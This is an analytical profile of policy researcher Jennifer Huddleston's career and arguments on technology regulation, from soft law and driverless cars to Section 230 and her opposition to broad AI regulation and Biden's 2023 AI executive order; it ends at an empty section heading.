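# Jennifer Huddleston's career in technology policy, from the Mercatus Center and NetChoice to the Cato Institute

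## Education, early posts and four employers

Jennifer Huddleston is an American lawyer and policy researcher who writes about how law should treat new technologies. She is a senior fellow in technology policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, where she argues against broad regulation of artificial intelligence. Her recent posts there include *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (September 2026) and *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (November 2026), which argues that policy holding back open-source models would hurt the American industry.

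She came to AI from internet law and administrative law, the law of what government agencies may do. The Mercatus Center's *Jennifer Huddleston*, a profile from an earlier employer, lists her subjects as including judicial deference (how far courts accept an agency's reading of a statute), the liability of internet platforms, driverless cars and data privacy. Silicon Flatirons' *Jennifer Huddleston*, a speaker page from a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, identifies her as a senior fellow at Cato but lists only antitrust, online speech and data privacy. Her current profile, the Cato Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston*, lists AI first. All three mention her interest in "the interactions between technology and the administrative state". She first made many of her current arguments about AI in her work on cars, websites and personal data.

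### Schooling and posts

Huddleston comes from Alabama. She has a BA in political science from Wellesley College and a law degree from the University of Alabama, and is a member of the Alabama bar. Before law school she taught maths to upper elementary pupils in the Mississippi Delta for Teach for America, which places teachers in poor districts, according to NetChoice's *Jennifer Huddleston*. She also worked before law school for the Charles Koch Foundation, the grant-making charity of the industrialist Charles Koch, a long-standing funder of free-market research. It is unclear which job came first.

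She also went through the Koch Associate Program, run by the Charles Koch Institute, and the Frédéric Bastiat Fellowship at Mercatus. She could have done the Koch programme at any point in these years. She most likely held the fellowship during law school, since Mercatus founded it in 2014 for graduate students, according to the center's *History and Timeline*. America's Future's *An Interview with Megan Hansen, Bastiat Fellow* (2015) describes a one-year programme worth up to $5,000, built around discussions with Mercatus scholars. It covered three schools of political economy: the Austrian (Friedrich Hayek, on knowledge that no central planner can gather), the Virginian (James Buchanan, on the self-interest of officials) and the Bloomington (Elinor Ostrom, on communities that govern shared resources themselves). A student persuaded by all three would be wary of regulators who try to plan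 ahead for a technology.

Huddleston then became a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University in northern Virginia. The centre is a separate charity, though the university's provost appoints its faculty director, the economist Tyler Cowen. Its staff write papers, support graduate students and present their findings to officials. Huddleston testified to Congress on driverless cars and to state legislators in Pennsylvania and North Dakota on data privacy. Her earliest papers appeared under the names Jennifer Skees and Jennifer Huddleston Skees.

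Judging by her publications, Huddleston seems to have joined Mercatus in 2017 or 2018. Her posts on the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog on technology policy, began on 7 August 2017, and by December 2018 she had a paper on soft law forthcoming with Adam Thierer, then at Mercatus, and Ryan Hagemann. She probably stayed until about the start of 2020, since Mercatus lists her commentary on the suit that Uber and Postmates filed against California's gig-work law at the end of December 2019. Her last post on the blog, on 12 July 2021, was *Is the FTC's Antitrust Enforcement Still Focused on Consumers?* (Huddleston, 2021), which criticised a change of policy at the Federal Trade Commission.

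By the autumn of 2020 she was at the American Action Forum, where she published a five-part series on the presidential candidates' technology policies before the November election. The American Action Forum's *Jennifer Huddleston* lists her as director of technology and innovation policy. The Forum is a centre-right policy institute led by Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office. Its work is closer to the daily business of Congress than a university centre's, with quick analysis of current proposals in health, tax, trade and technology. According to its *About*, the Forum stays neutral in elections and leaves most lobbying for particular bills to a sister body, the American Action Network, which has spent money to help elect Republicans.

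Unlike her first two employers, NetChoice is a trade association, whose members pay it to advance their interests. Marketplace's *How NetChoice became Big Tech's ally against social media regulation* names Meta, X and Google among those members. NetChoice's *2021 In Review* (2022) counts 37 members and, in a single year, 82 meetings on Capitol Hill and 120 filings of testimony and legal documents, 99 of them in the states. It also approvingly quotes Politico's description of the group as "tech's most aggressive lobbying presence in DC". According to NetChoice's *About Us*, the group has also sued Maine, Maryland, Florida and Texas, the last two over laws on how platforms moderate content. Huddleston was policy counsel. Her job was to analyse state and federal legislation, and her NetChoice profile doesn't mention any courtroom work.

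She joined NetChoice after November 2020 and probably by April 2022, the date on the website folder that holds her NetChoice photograph. The folder date is weak evidence because websites move their files, but it fits the other evidence. She had left by 12 September 2023, when she hosted a Cato event on European and American AI proposals, according to the Technology Liberation Front's *EVENT VIDEO* (2023), published the same day.

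At Cato, Huddleston was a research fellow, the title on an older Silicon Flatirons page, before she became a senior fellow. Stand Together's speaker page, *Jennifer Huddleston*, lists her as a senior fellow for an event whose code suggests she had been promoted by 2025. Cato has been a research institute since 1977 and says it supports individual liberty and limited government. Unlike NetChoice, it does not represent members or lobby, and its scholars publish their views under their own names. During her last two jobs, Huddleston has also taught as an adjunct professor at George Mason's Antonin Scalia Law School.

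### Terms that run through her work

*Permissionless innovation* is the view that people should be free by default to build and sell new technologies, and that government should regulate only once someone has shown a real harm. Until then, ordinary law on fraud, negligence or property deals with any problems. Thierer did much to popularise the term. It was still one of Huddleston's topics when she was a senior fellow, and the notes to a podcast interview with her from that time, The Federal Newswire's *Ep. 137*, list it alongside AI regulation.

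Under the *precautionary approach*, government restricts a technology, or makes its developer seek approval, until someone has shown it to be safe. The case for this is strongest where a harm would be vast or irreversible, because a lawsuit afterwards could not repair it. Huddleston acknowledged this in a May 2020 post on fears about 5G phone masts, calling it "completely rational to want to avoid catastrophic and irreversible harms". She objected to unfounded fears, which delay useful technologies, and cited research suggesting that health scares had slowed the spread of electricity in the home. The two approaches therefore need not conflict over every technology, but they differ on which dangers are real and irreversible enough to justify delay.

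*Section 230*, part of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A person defamed in a comment can sue the commenter but generally not the website. The law also protects a service's own decisions about what to take down. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and copyright. Huddleston argued in August 2017 that Section 230 mostly wrote down principles that judges had already reached in earlier cases, such as the one over whether makers of video recorders were liable for their customers' copyright infringement. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, sits on NetChoice's board.

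*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also divide a subject with the states. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2017 bill that Huddleston discussed in one of her first posts, would have put the design and performance of driverless cars under a federal agency and left licensing and insurance to the states. Companies that operate nationally tend to want a ceiling because otherwise they may have to comply with a *patchwork* of differing state laws.

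### Funding and the question of independence

Charles Koch's money has supported organisations at nearly every stage of Huddleston's career. She worked for his foundation and trained in his institute's programme. Mercatus and the American Action Forum have taken grants from Koch bodies, and Koch co-founded Cato. She also worked at NetChoice, which Google and Meta fund. This invites the objection that funders with a stake in light regulation have paid for research that recommends it.

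The published accounts support this to differing degrees. SourceWatch, a site critical of corporate influence, reports in *Mercatus Center* that the center received $8.8 million from the Charles G. Koch Foundation between 2002 and 2012. The Mercatus Center says 58% of its support comes from foundations, 40% from individuals and 2% from businesses, but those shares appear to be old, because *Mercatus Center*, a copy of an earlier Wikipedia article, gives the same foundation and individual figures for 2011. ProPublica, which publishes charities' tax filings, shows that the center had revenue of $39.3 million in the year to August 2024, almost all of it from gifts. Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, compiled from such filings, lists $24.6 million in 2024 from the George Mason University Foundation, a charity that handles private gifts to the university, but does not name the original donors.

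In 2018 George Mason University released old agreements that gave Koch's foundation and other donors a say in selecting and reviewing some professors. The foundation replied that the agreements had not let it cause the university to hire anyone or decide what professors taught or researched. DeSmog's *Mercatus Center, George Mason University* contrasts this reply with the university's earlier assurances. The episode is a fair reason to distrust general promises of independence, but it concerned professorships, and Huddleston was a research fellow.

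The American Action Forum's recorded donors look more like the general business lobby than the technology industry. Grantable's *American Action Forum Inc* lists $4.9 million in grants from 2020 to 2024, led by the sister network ($1.25 million) and the drug makers' association PhRMA ($1.17 million). The Charles Koch Institute gave $250,000 in 2020, the year Huddleston's work first appears at the Forum, and the Verizon Foundation gave $25,000. Such lists come from grantmakers' filings, so direct gifts from companies or individuals would not appear in them.

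Cato reports little corporate funding. The Cato Institute's *Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* show $1.9 million from corporations out of $74.3 million in revenue, under 3%, compared with $48.1 million from individuals and $5.6 million from foundations. Some of the original donors are also hidden, since AllSides' *Cato Institute Media Bias* notes $1.3 million in 2024 from DonorsTrust, a fund that passes on other people's donations. In 2012 Charles and David Koch sued over control of the institute's shares, and Cato's president, Ed Crane, publicly accused Charles of wanting to make it "a political entity that might better support his partisan agenda", as quoted by InfluenceWatch. Under the settlement Crane retired and Charles Koch stayed off the board, though David kept his seat, according to EBSCO's *The Cato Institute*. EBSCO still lists the Koch foundation among Cato's donors, but its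 funding is weak evidence of Koch control.

There is less to uncover about NetChoice, because its purpose is to represent its members. Accountable Tech's *Interested Parties Memorandum* (2024) accuses Google, Meta and X of running a "shadow campaign" against regulation through NetChoice's lawsuits. Accountable Tech is a campaign group, and the memo advised progressives on how to use the issue, so the wording is partisan. But NetChoice itself advertises the underlying facts that the companies are members and that it sues states.

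In September 2025, Huddleston sent the Justice Department and the National Economic Council her views on state technology laws. *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information* states that they do "not represent the views of any particular party or special interest group". The Cato Institute's *Funding Sources* supports her statement, since it rules out government money, contract research and lobbying, and describes scholars as holding their views independently. It also mentions an internal review "to ensure consistency with the Institute's mission", so a Cato fellow may be free of donor influence but not free to conclude, in a Cato paper, that AI needs a powerful new regulator. Her statement is best read as a claim about whom she speaks for, and nothing in the financial records contradicts that claim.

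The dates only partly settle whether money shaped Huddleston's views. In September 2018, at least two years before she joined NetChoice, she was already arguing that government should not force social media companies to carry all political viewpoints, a position NetChoice later argued in court in Florida and Texas. The technology companies therefore did not pay her to adopt that opinion. Her views before and after the Koch programmes and Mercatus cannot be compared in the same way, because her earliest dated posts come after her work for the Koch foundation. She may have learned her outlook in those places or chosen them because she already shared it, and a list of grants cannot show which.

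## Work before AI, 2018 to 2022: driverless cars, privacy and online platforms

Huddleston's most ambitious early work was *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, a long law review article on how agencies steer new technologies without writing formal rules. She wrote it, under the surname Skees, with Ryan Hagemann and Adam Thierer. It appeared in volume 17 of the Colorado Technology Law Journal, which later citations date to either 2018 or 2019. At the time, Hagemann ran technology policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank; he later went to IBM. Thierer was her colleague at Mercatus and later moved to the R Street Institute.

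The three argued that America was watching "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system". Statutes and formal regulations, which they called hard law, were giving way to soft law, meaning guidance, standards, voluntary codes and consultations that shape conduct but are not directly enforceable.

### Why agencies turn to soft law

The main cause they gave was the *pacing problem*, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Cheap chips, sensors and software had spread from computing into cars, medicine and aviation, where the rules were written for older machines. The three made this argument in slides for a February 2018 conference in Boulder. The organisers published the slides in one file with Kovacic's *Designing U.S. Regulatory Institutions for the 21st Century* (2018). The slides pair the pacing problem with a dilemma that David Collingridge described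 in 1980. Early in a technology's life nobody can foresee its harms, and by the time the harms show, the technology is so embedded that controlling it is slow and expensive. Someone who favours precaution could draw the opposite lesson from Collingridge and regulate early, while change is still easy.

The Boulder slides add four other pressures. Some companies ignore rules they dislike, as Uber and Airbnb did. Others move to places with friendlier rules, and the slides cite driverless cars in Singapore and the genetic testing company 23andMe in Britain. Some technologies, such as driverless cars, were "born captive" because a transport regulator already existed, while social networks and AI were "born free". The last pressure is "demosclerosis", the journalist Jonathan Rauch's word for a government too clogged to adapt.

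An agency in this position has an awkward choice. A formal rule normally requires a published proposal and a period for public comment, and it may be out of date when it takes effect. Silence is also costly, because investors and insurers want some idea of what the agency will tolerate. Soft law lets the agency speak without committing itself for years. The main kinds in the slides, with examples from there and from Huddleston's own writing, are:

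- guidance documents, such as the Food and Drug Administration's on medical phone apps
- "sandboxes", in which a company tries out a product in consultation with its regulator, as Arizona arranged for financial technology
- multistakeholder processes, in which officials, companies and campaigners negotiate, as they did over drones and privacy
- agency workshops and reports, such as the Federal Trade Commission's on internet-connected devices
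- best practices and codes of conduct, including one for commercial facial recognition
- self-regulation by an industry, sometimes with official oversight.

In the American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About "Soft Law"*, Hagemann later distinguished the documents from the process that produces them. He wrote that the documents get their legitimacy from open, consensus-seeking negotiation. A guidance document that an agency drafts alone would fail that test.

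The article's case studies cover driverless cars, commercial drones, connected devices and advanced medical technology. The practice dates back to at least 1906, when the federal Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had to tell people that its published opinions on food law were only advice. By 2018, according to the slides, the FDA was issuing more than 100 guidance documents a year. For digital technology, the authors traced the model to the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead.

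They concluded that soft law would become the norm for many technologies, "for better or worse". The slides call the conclusions "somewhat reluctant" and adapt Churchill's remark about democracy to say that soft law may be the worst form of technological governance except for the others. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) wrote that soft law was already "the new normal". The forecast has held up better in Congress than in the states. The Federation of American Scientists, writing about AI, describes federal bills stuck in committee while states including Colorado and California pass binding laws.

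### The accountability problem

Soft law is flexible partly because it avoids the procedures that restrain agencies. A company that dislikes a formal rule can comment on the draft and then sue. If an official merely "encourages" something, there may be nothing to sue over, yet few companies want to annoy their regulator. Conservatives therefore suspected that soft law was a way around Congress and the courts, while progressives suspected that it let industry avoid real obligations. *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World*, the three authors' October 2018 essay for the Mercatus Center, conceded that "both sides have a point" but answered that something had to fill the gap.

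Huddleston made the case to a wider audience in The Hill's *Is 'soft law' the solution for tech policy problems?*, which warned that soft law could become "soft despotism" without checks from legislatures and courts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which is on her own side of politics, replied in *Limits of 'Soft Law' Approach to Tech Regulation*. It accepted sandboxes but distrusted guidance, which a colleague of the reply's author had called "regulatory dark matter". The institute argued that government should rigorously enforce any rule that is necessary and leave other matters to trade associations and professional societies. This is a stronger objection than the complaint about procedure, because it denies that agencies have a gap to fill. The best answer from Huddleston and her co-authors is that old binding rules already cover cars, aircraft and medical devices, so an agency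 that says nothing about those products leaves the old rules in force.

Their remedies included White House review of guidance, annual reports on regulatory activity, budget cuts for agencies that abuse their power, and less deference from judges. The slides also proposed three reforms to consider before turning to soft law. The first would write permissionless innovation into law by requiring opponents of a new technology to prove that it was against the public interest. Under the other two, technology rules would expire within two years, and no company would face stricter rules than its least regulated competitor.

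A year later, in *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology*, Huddleston (2019) asked what would happen if someone challenged soft law in court. The answer depended on three doctrines, each named after a Supreme Court case. Under *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under *Auer*, they gave even more weight to an agency's reading of its own regulations. Under *Skidmore*, the doctrine most likely to cover informal guidance, they gave an agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning justified.

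Her clearest example is Flytenow, a website where private pilots could find passengers to share the cost of a flight, as they had long done on airport noticeboards. The Federal Aviation Administration decided that pilots using the site were common carriers, which need a commercial licence, and in 2015 a federal appeals court deferred to the agency under *Auer*. Her second example is 23andMe, which stopped selling a test for about 250 genetic conditions after a 2013 warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration. It later negotiated permission to sell a test for 10, without going to court. She pointed out that because such disputes end in private, the next company has no precedent to rely on.

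Huddleston wanted agencies to invite public comment on guidance and Congress to define their powers more tightly. She also warned that if Congress makes formal rules harder to issue, agencies may issue more informal ones. She thought change was most likely to come from the courts, and expected the Supreme Court to reconsider deference to agencies when the right case came along.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. But Huddleston had written that *Chevron* would rarely apply to the informal guidance that governs technology, and the Court left *Skidmore* in place. Her paper may also have overstated the danger from *Skidmore*. She predicted that courts would "likely" defer to a reinterpretation of guidance, but according to the table in the 2018 slides, such deference depends on how thorough, consistent and persuasive the agency has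 been. The larger problem for companies was that they might give in before any judge saw the case, as 23andMe did.

### Driverless cars

The three authors' fullest example was the U.S. Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles. The department issued the first version in 2016, built around a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers, and raised the possibility that they would need approval before selling a vehicle. It dropped that idea in 2017, and in October 2018 it released a third version, *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, usually called AV 3.0.

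AV 3.0 encouraged developers to publish safety self-assessments, follow recognised cybersecurity practices and report vulnerabilities to an industry clearing house. For road tests, it suggested they consider monitoring the human driver's attention or adding a second driver. It also asked them to share safety data, consult disabled people early in the design, and work with police and fire crews who might have to handle a damaged vehicle after a crash. These steps were voluntary, but makers still had to certify that their vehicles met binding federal safety standards. Many of those standards assumed a human at the wheel, so the department promised to interpret "driver" to include an automated system.

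Huddleston responded on 30 November 2018 with Trace Mitchell, a research assistant at Mercatus who later worked at NetChoice. In *Continuing DOT's Automated Vehicle Soft-Law Approach Will Encourage Innovation and Promote Safety* (Skees and Mitchell 2018), they praised the department for its humility and for abandoning pre-market approval. The 2016 version had cited aircraft certification, which takes three to five years, as a model.

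Along with their praise, Skees and Mitchell asked whether the department could act against a maker that met every binding standard but ignored some of the advice, and how the maker would contest that. So far regulators had relied on the older standards. In October 2018, for example, they stopped a driverless shuttle in Florida from carrying children to school because its operator had not disclosed that use. Skees and Mitchell also asked whether a company could formally seek to deviate from the recommendations, and how anyone would know when a version was final, since the department numbered its guidance like software.

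They also worried that a large state could impose stricter standards and undo the benefit of flexible federal guidance, because federal law did not clearly preempt state rules on automated vehicles. They suggested that the department clarify whether its guidance was a minimum for the states. A minimum would address lax state rules but still allow states to set stricter ones.

Safety campaigners thought the department had asked for far too little. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called AV 3.0 "completely hands-off" and criticised Congress for a bill that set no minimum safety standards before testing on public roads. The dispute is about who bears the risk while the technology matures. Pedestrians do not choose to take part in road tests, and one died in March 2018 when a car under automated control hit her.

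Huddleston argued that delaying driverless cars also leads to deaths. In May 2019, she and Brent Skorup, a senior research fellow at Mercatus who later joined Cato, sent a House subcommittee their comment on a request by General Motors for exemptions from the safety standards (Huddleston and Skorup 2019, *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles*). The comment cited a model by Thierer and Caleb Watney in which a 10 percent delay in deployment meant about 34,000 additional deaths over 30 years. It also cited a RAND Corporation study which estimated that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles could lead to up to half a million deaths in the long term.

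These numbers are a good reason not to demand perfection. They show much less about any particular safety rule, because the model assumes a delay instead of estimating how much a given rule would cause. A short review that caught a dangerous fault might speed up adoption by preventing an industry scandal.

Huddleston and Skorup called soft law a "second-best solution" and described case-by-case exemptions as a stopgap until the department updated its standards. They warned that relying on exemptions for too long could slow development. Later sources support this warning. Owens (2025), a policy brief from George Mason University, found that developers still needed more certainty about the rules for future fleets. In February 2026, the head of the industry's association asked the Senate for a comprehensive federal framework (Farrah, *Hit the Road, Mac*, 2026). Soft law helped companies start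 testing, but it has not given them the settled rules they want before building at scale.

### Privacy, platforms and antitrust

Huddleston raised the same concern about a patchwork of state laws in her work on data privacy. California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and other states began to consider their own. A website cannot easily tell which state's rules apply to each visitor, so a company may have to run several systems or apply the strictest law everywhere. The Mercatus Center lists her testimony in North Dakota and Pennsylvania, along with a commentary titled *State Data Privacy Laws May Well Be Unconstitutional*.

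The constitutional case against state privacy laws has two parts. Courts have read the clause that lets Congress regulate interstate commerce as also limiting states that burden such commerce too heavily, and a California privacy law plainly affects companies elsewhere. The First Amendment may also protect some collection and sharing of information as speech. The commerce argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs that mostly affected farmers in other states. The Court rejected the idea that such out-of-state effects nearly always make a law unconstitutional. The practical complaint about cost still stands after that ruling, but it is an argument for Congress to act.

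Huddleston also testified to Congress on *Antitrust and the Debate Over Data Privacy*. Critics of the large platforms say that weak competition lets Google or Facebook collect more data than users would otherwise accept. Opponents of broad privacy rules, including Huddleston, reply that regulation can entrench those companies because, unlike start-ups, they can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance software over billions of users. Both effects can occur at once. Exempting small firms would reduce the second effect, but a growing company would then face a sudden jump in costs when it outgrew the exemption.

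Huddleston's main work on online speech was another article with Skorup, *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law, Section 230, and the Future of Online Curation*, published in the Oklahoma Law Review in 2020. It developed her 2017 claim that Section 230 mostly codified what judges had already decided. Long before the internet, courts had begun to excuse newspapers that reprinted false wire-service stories in good faith, and Skorup and Huddleston treated the 1996 law as a continuation of that trend. This history makes Section 230 look less like a special favour to technology companies, but it does not show that courts would have reached the same result without Congress. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards, and Congress wrote Section 230 partly to reverse that decision.

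Huddleston thought a 2018 change to the law showed how such changes could go wrong. Congress had removed some of the protection for services that facilitate sex trafficking, and she wrote that this had "significant spillover effects on online speech". Craigslist, for example, closed its personal ads. She also objected to informal government pressure on companies. The Federal Communications Commission had once influenced broadcasters through letters and hints, a practice known as "regulation by raised eyebrow". She saw something similar when members of Congress told social media executives to change their policies or expect regulation.

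Her antitrust writing also aimed to keep officials within stated limits. In 2019 she praised an earlier Congress for restricting the Federal Trade Commission's budget until the agency put in writing how it would use its power over unfair practices. In July 2021, while at the American Action Forum, she published a post on the commission eleven days after it withdrew a 2015 statement tying its unfair competition cases to consumer welfare. Under that standard, a company's size alone is not an offence, and the government has to show harm to consumers, such as higher prices or lower quality.

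### AI before it was her subject

AI is one example among many in Huddleston's early papers. The 2018 slides include White House reports on AI as examples of soft law, and the Mercatus Center essay lists AI among the sectors where officials were using soft law.

In 2019, Huddleston wrote that because Congress had not put any agency in charge of AI, several could claim a part of it by stretching powers they already had. A 2013 Supreme Court decision, *City of Arlington v. FCC*, made this easier by requiring judges to defer to an agency's view of its own jurisdiction where the statute was unclear. She pointed to health apps, where the Food and Drug Administration's definitions did not mention AI or machine learning in diagnosis. A developer might follow the Federal Trade Commission's privacy advice and then learn that another agency considered its app a medical device. She was concerned with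 which officials would have power over AI and who could check them, and did not discuss what the systems themselves might do.

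## AI enters her work at Cato, 2022 to 2024

AI became central to Huddleston's work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but she had written about it before. In March 2020, by then at the American Action Forum, she responded to a White House draft memo on how agencies should regulate AI. Her *Comments regarding "Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications"* (2020) recommended soft law. While still at NetChoice, she discussed AI with Thierer on *The Implications of AI Innovation and Regulation* (2023), a podcast from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. By that summer she had moved to Cato, and policymakers in Washington were debating whether AI needed a licensing system or its own regulator.

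### Against regulating AI "writ large"

On 11 July 2023 the business news site PYMNTS published *Cato Institute* (2023), an interview with Huddleston. Asked whether Congress might become the regulator of the whole AI industry, she said she had "a lot of caution around calls to say 'regulate AI writ large.'" She said AI already handled everyday jobs such as customer service chats and returns to online shops, and that a harm in farming might look nothing like one in education. She wanted any rule to address a specific, clear-cut harm.

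She also wanted Congress to formally delegate the power to regulate AI before any agency used it, because several agencies might rush to claim that power. She had raised the same worry in 2019 in her paper on judicial deference, where AI was a side issue.

She had made the fuller argument a month earlier, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked how to make AI systems accountable. Huddleston (2023), in *Comments Regarding AI Accountability Policy*, began with the difficulty of defining AI. If AI means any machine that does a task requiring human intelligence, a law on AI also covers search engines and traffic directions. She argued that a licensing system would apply the precautionary approach to all these products and favour companies already in the market, and that a single AI regulator would gain power over almost every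 industry. She proposed soft law instead, such as multistakeholder groups to develop best practices.

In her comments, Huddleston did accept regulation of particular uses that posed "catastrophic, irreversible, irreparable risks that are likely to occur". In a later statement on AI transparency, she said regulation should be reserved for specific harms or for uses "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible".

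Huddleston's test requires harm to be "likely," so a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe would not meet it. People who fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon, or that it will escape human control, often argue that even a small chance justifies acting in advance. Huddleston did not explain in either document why the threshold should be so high.

### Four principles

In November 2023 Huddleston turned these objections into policy proposals in *What Might Good AI Policy Look Like?*, a post for the Cato Institute. She complained that the debate presumed AI was dangerous, and offered four principles for keeping the light-touch approach that the United States had taken to the internet. She still endorsed these principles in another Cato post in June 2026.

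Her first principle was to start with existing law. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that they remained responsible for decisions they left to a "black-box" model. Officials should look for gaps only after reviewing such laws. They should also use the review to find old rules that block useful applications, and she suggested sandboxes in health care and finance, where existing rules could make compliance impossible. This principle clearly draws on her earlier work, since the 2018 slides had recommended sandboxes and her comments on driverless cars dealt with safety standards written for cars with human drivers.

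Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that people often do not know which factors an AI system weighed in deciding on their credit or housing. An applicant who does not know why a lender refused her will struggle to prove discrimination under existing law. Huddleston wanted to address such problems by clarifying existing law, but she opposed broad disclosure rules. She argued that if spellcheckers and search engines all carried an AI label, people would stop reading the labels. This is a good argument against labelling every product, but it does not apply to requiring lenders to explain refusals.

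The second principle was preemption. At least 25 states had considered AI legislation in 2023, and Huddleston wanted any federal framework to prevent a patchwork of state laws, as she had in her work on data privacy. She would still have left states some authority, following the approach some states had taken with cities that banned home-sharing services such as Airbnb. Those states stopped cities from imposing bans, or rules that amounted to bans, but left them in charge of noise and rubbish. Similarly, Congress could stop states from banning or broadly regulating AI while letting them decide how their own agencies used it. A state could not get around this by refusing to contract with any company that used AI.

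Her former Mercatus colleagues Hamilton, Koopman and Zaiac (2018) called for state action on home-sharing in *Land Use and Homesharing Regulation*, after Chicago's restrictions had effectively shut many homeowners out of the platforms. The Mercatus Center's *State Policymakers' Role in Protecting Short-Term Rental Rights in Ohio* makes the same distinction between bans and noise rules.

The comparison shows how to divide a subject between two levels of government, but it has limits. A city gets its powers from its state, which can generally take them back, while states have their own powers under the Constitution. It is also easier to tell a noise rule from a ban on renting than to say which AI laws belong to a state's "traditional role". States have long handled consumer protection, insurance and most criminal law, and AI affects all of these. That boundary became a practical problem in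 2025, when Congress considered the moratorium.

Huddleston's third principle was that education should come before regulation. She argued that people had learned to question photographs and video, and would learn to question AI-generated images too. She pointed to AI4K12, a project developing national guidelines for teaching AI in schools, and to a new Florida law requiring lessons on social media in grades six to twelve. In early November she had made a similar case to a Senate forum on elections. In *AI, Elections & Democracy*, Huddleston (2023) objected to compulsory warning labels on political material because they might apply to an advert edited only with a photo filter. She preferred to let platforms try different policies, and noted that Google already required disclosure in political adverts. This position extends her older view that government should not dictate how platforms handle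 speech, though teaching the public had little place in her earlier work.

Two months later, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Social norms take years to form, which is too slow to protect an upcoming election. But impersonating someone to keep people from voting is the kind of act Huddleston thought existing law could punish, and a labelling rule would not have stopped a caller who meant to deceive.

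Her last principle was that officials should use AI where it improves services, speak of it positively, and accept clear limits on its use in areas such as law enforcement. She praised an order from President Trump's first term that combined the promotion of AI in government with protections for privacy and civil liberties. Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* appears to summarise this order. The principle broadened her focus, since her earlier papers had mostly dealt with officials' power over companies. It was also the principle most likely to win over Democrats. At the 2024 hearing, Representative Ayanna Pressley attacked the Trump administration's use of AI against protesters and immigrants, and Neil Chilson, a witness on Huddleston's side, agreed that government use carried risks.

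### The Biden order and the Defense Production Act

Huddleston testified on 21 March 2024 at a House subcommittee hearing entitled "White House Overreach on AI". The hearing was about Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, had counted 136 reports, guidance documents and other products that the order required the government to produce.

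The main dispute was over section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed that law in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could secure supplies for national defence. Biden used it to make AI companies report to the Commerce Department. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) applies this duty to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

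Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how they guarded them
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

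In *White House Overreach on AI*, Huddleston (2024) objected that the order moved the country towards a precautionary and "permissioned" approach. She also argued that the president had taken over a decision that belonged to Congress, which was already holding hearings and considering bills. She wrote that even people who liked the policy should worry, because a later president with other views could use the same power.

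Huddleston told the subcommittee that developers had to "submit to government run 'red teaming'", but that part of her account was wrong. Section 4.2 required them to hand over test results, and until official guidance on testing was ready, they had to report only on certain tests that they had already conducted. Another section required the Energy Department to build its own tools for evaluating models, but companies did not have to submit their models to it. Section 4.2 did not require a licence either, so a company that had filed its reports could train and release a model without waiting for approval.

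Her description of a "permissioned" system is therefore better read as a prediction. She told members that the order signalled to innovators that they should expect to ask permission first, and that this might discourage investors. That was possible, but she gave no example of an abandoned project. Her evidence for what was at stake was also weaker than it looked. She cited Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over a decade, but the article in her footnote introduces them as "optimistic forecasts".

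Her argument about the president's authority was stronger. Chilson made the legal case in more detail, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He argued that America led the world in AI, so the Defense Production Act had no shortage to fix, and that reporting requirements would not produce more AI. Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, replied that Congress had left a vacuum. That Congress had passed 31 laws, about half of them to name post offices, and none of the 28 AI bills that Chilson mentioned. Turner Lee added that the order followed years of consultation and that clear expectations would help companies invest.

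Connolly's reply is a good political defence, but inaction by Congress does not expand the powers an old statute grants. The order's defenders had a better legal argument in the act's separate power to gather information from industry, which the Commerce Department had long used to survey defence suppliers. Thierer and Chilson said they knew of no earlier use of the act to extract information, but these surveys weaken the claim that the reporting duty had no precedent. The government would still have had to show that tests for dangerous behaviour served the act's purpose.

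The courts never settled the question. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), and another order that month required officials to review everything done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). Huddleston had warned that power is hard to take back once the executive claims it. In this case the claim lasted less than 15 months, although a future president could still cite it as precedent.

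### Thierer's testimony and the soft-law question

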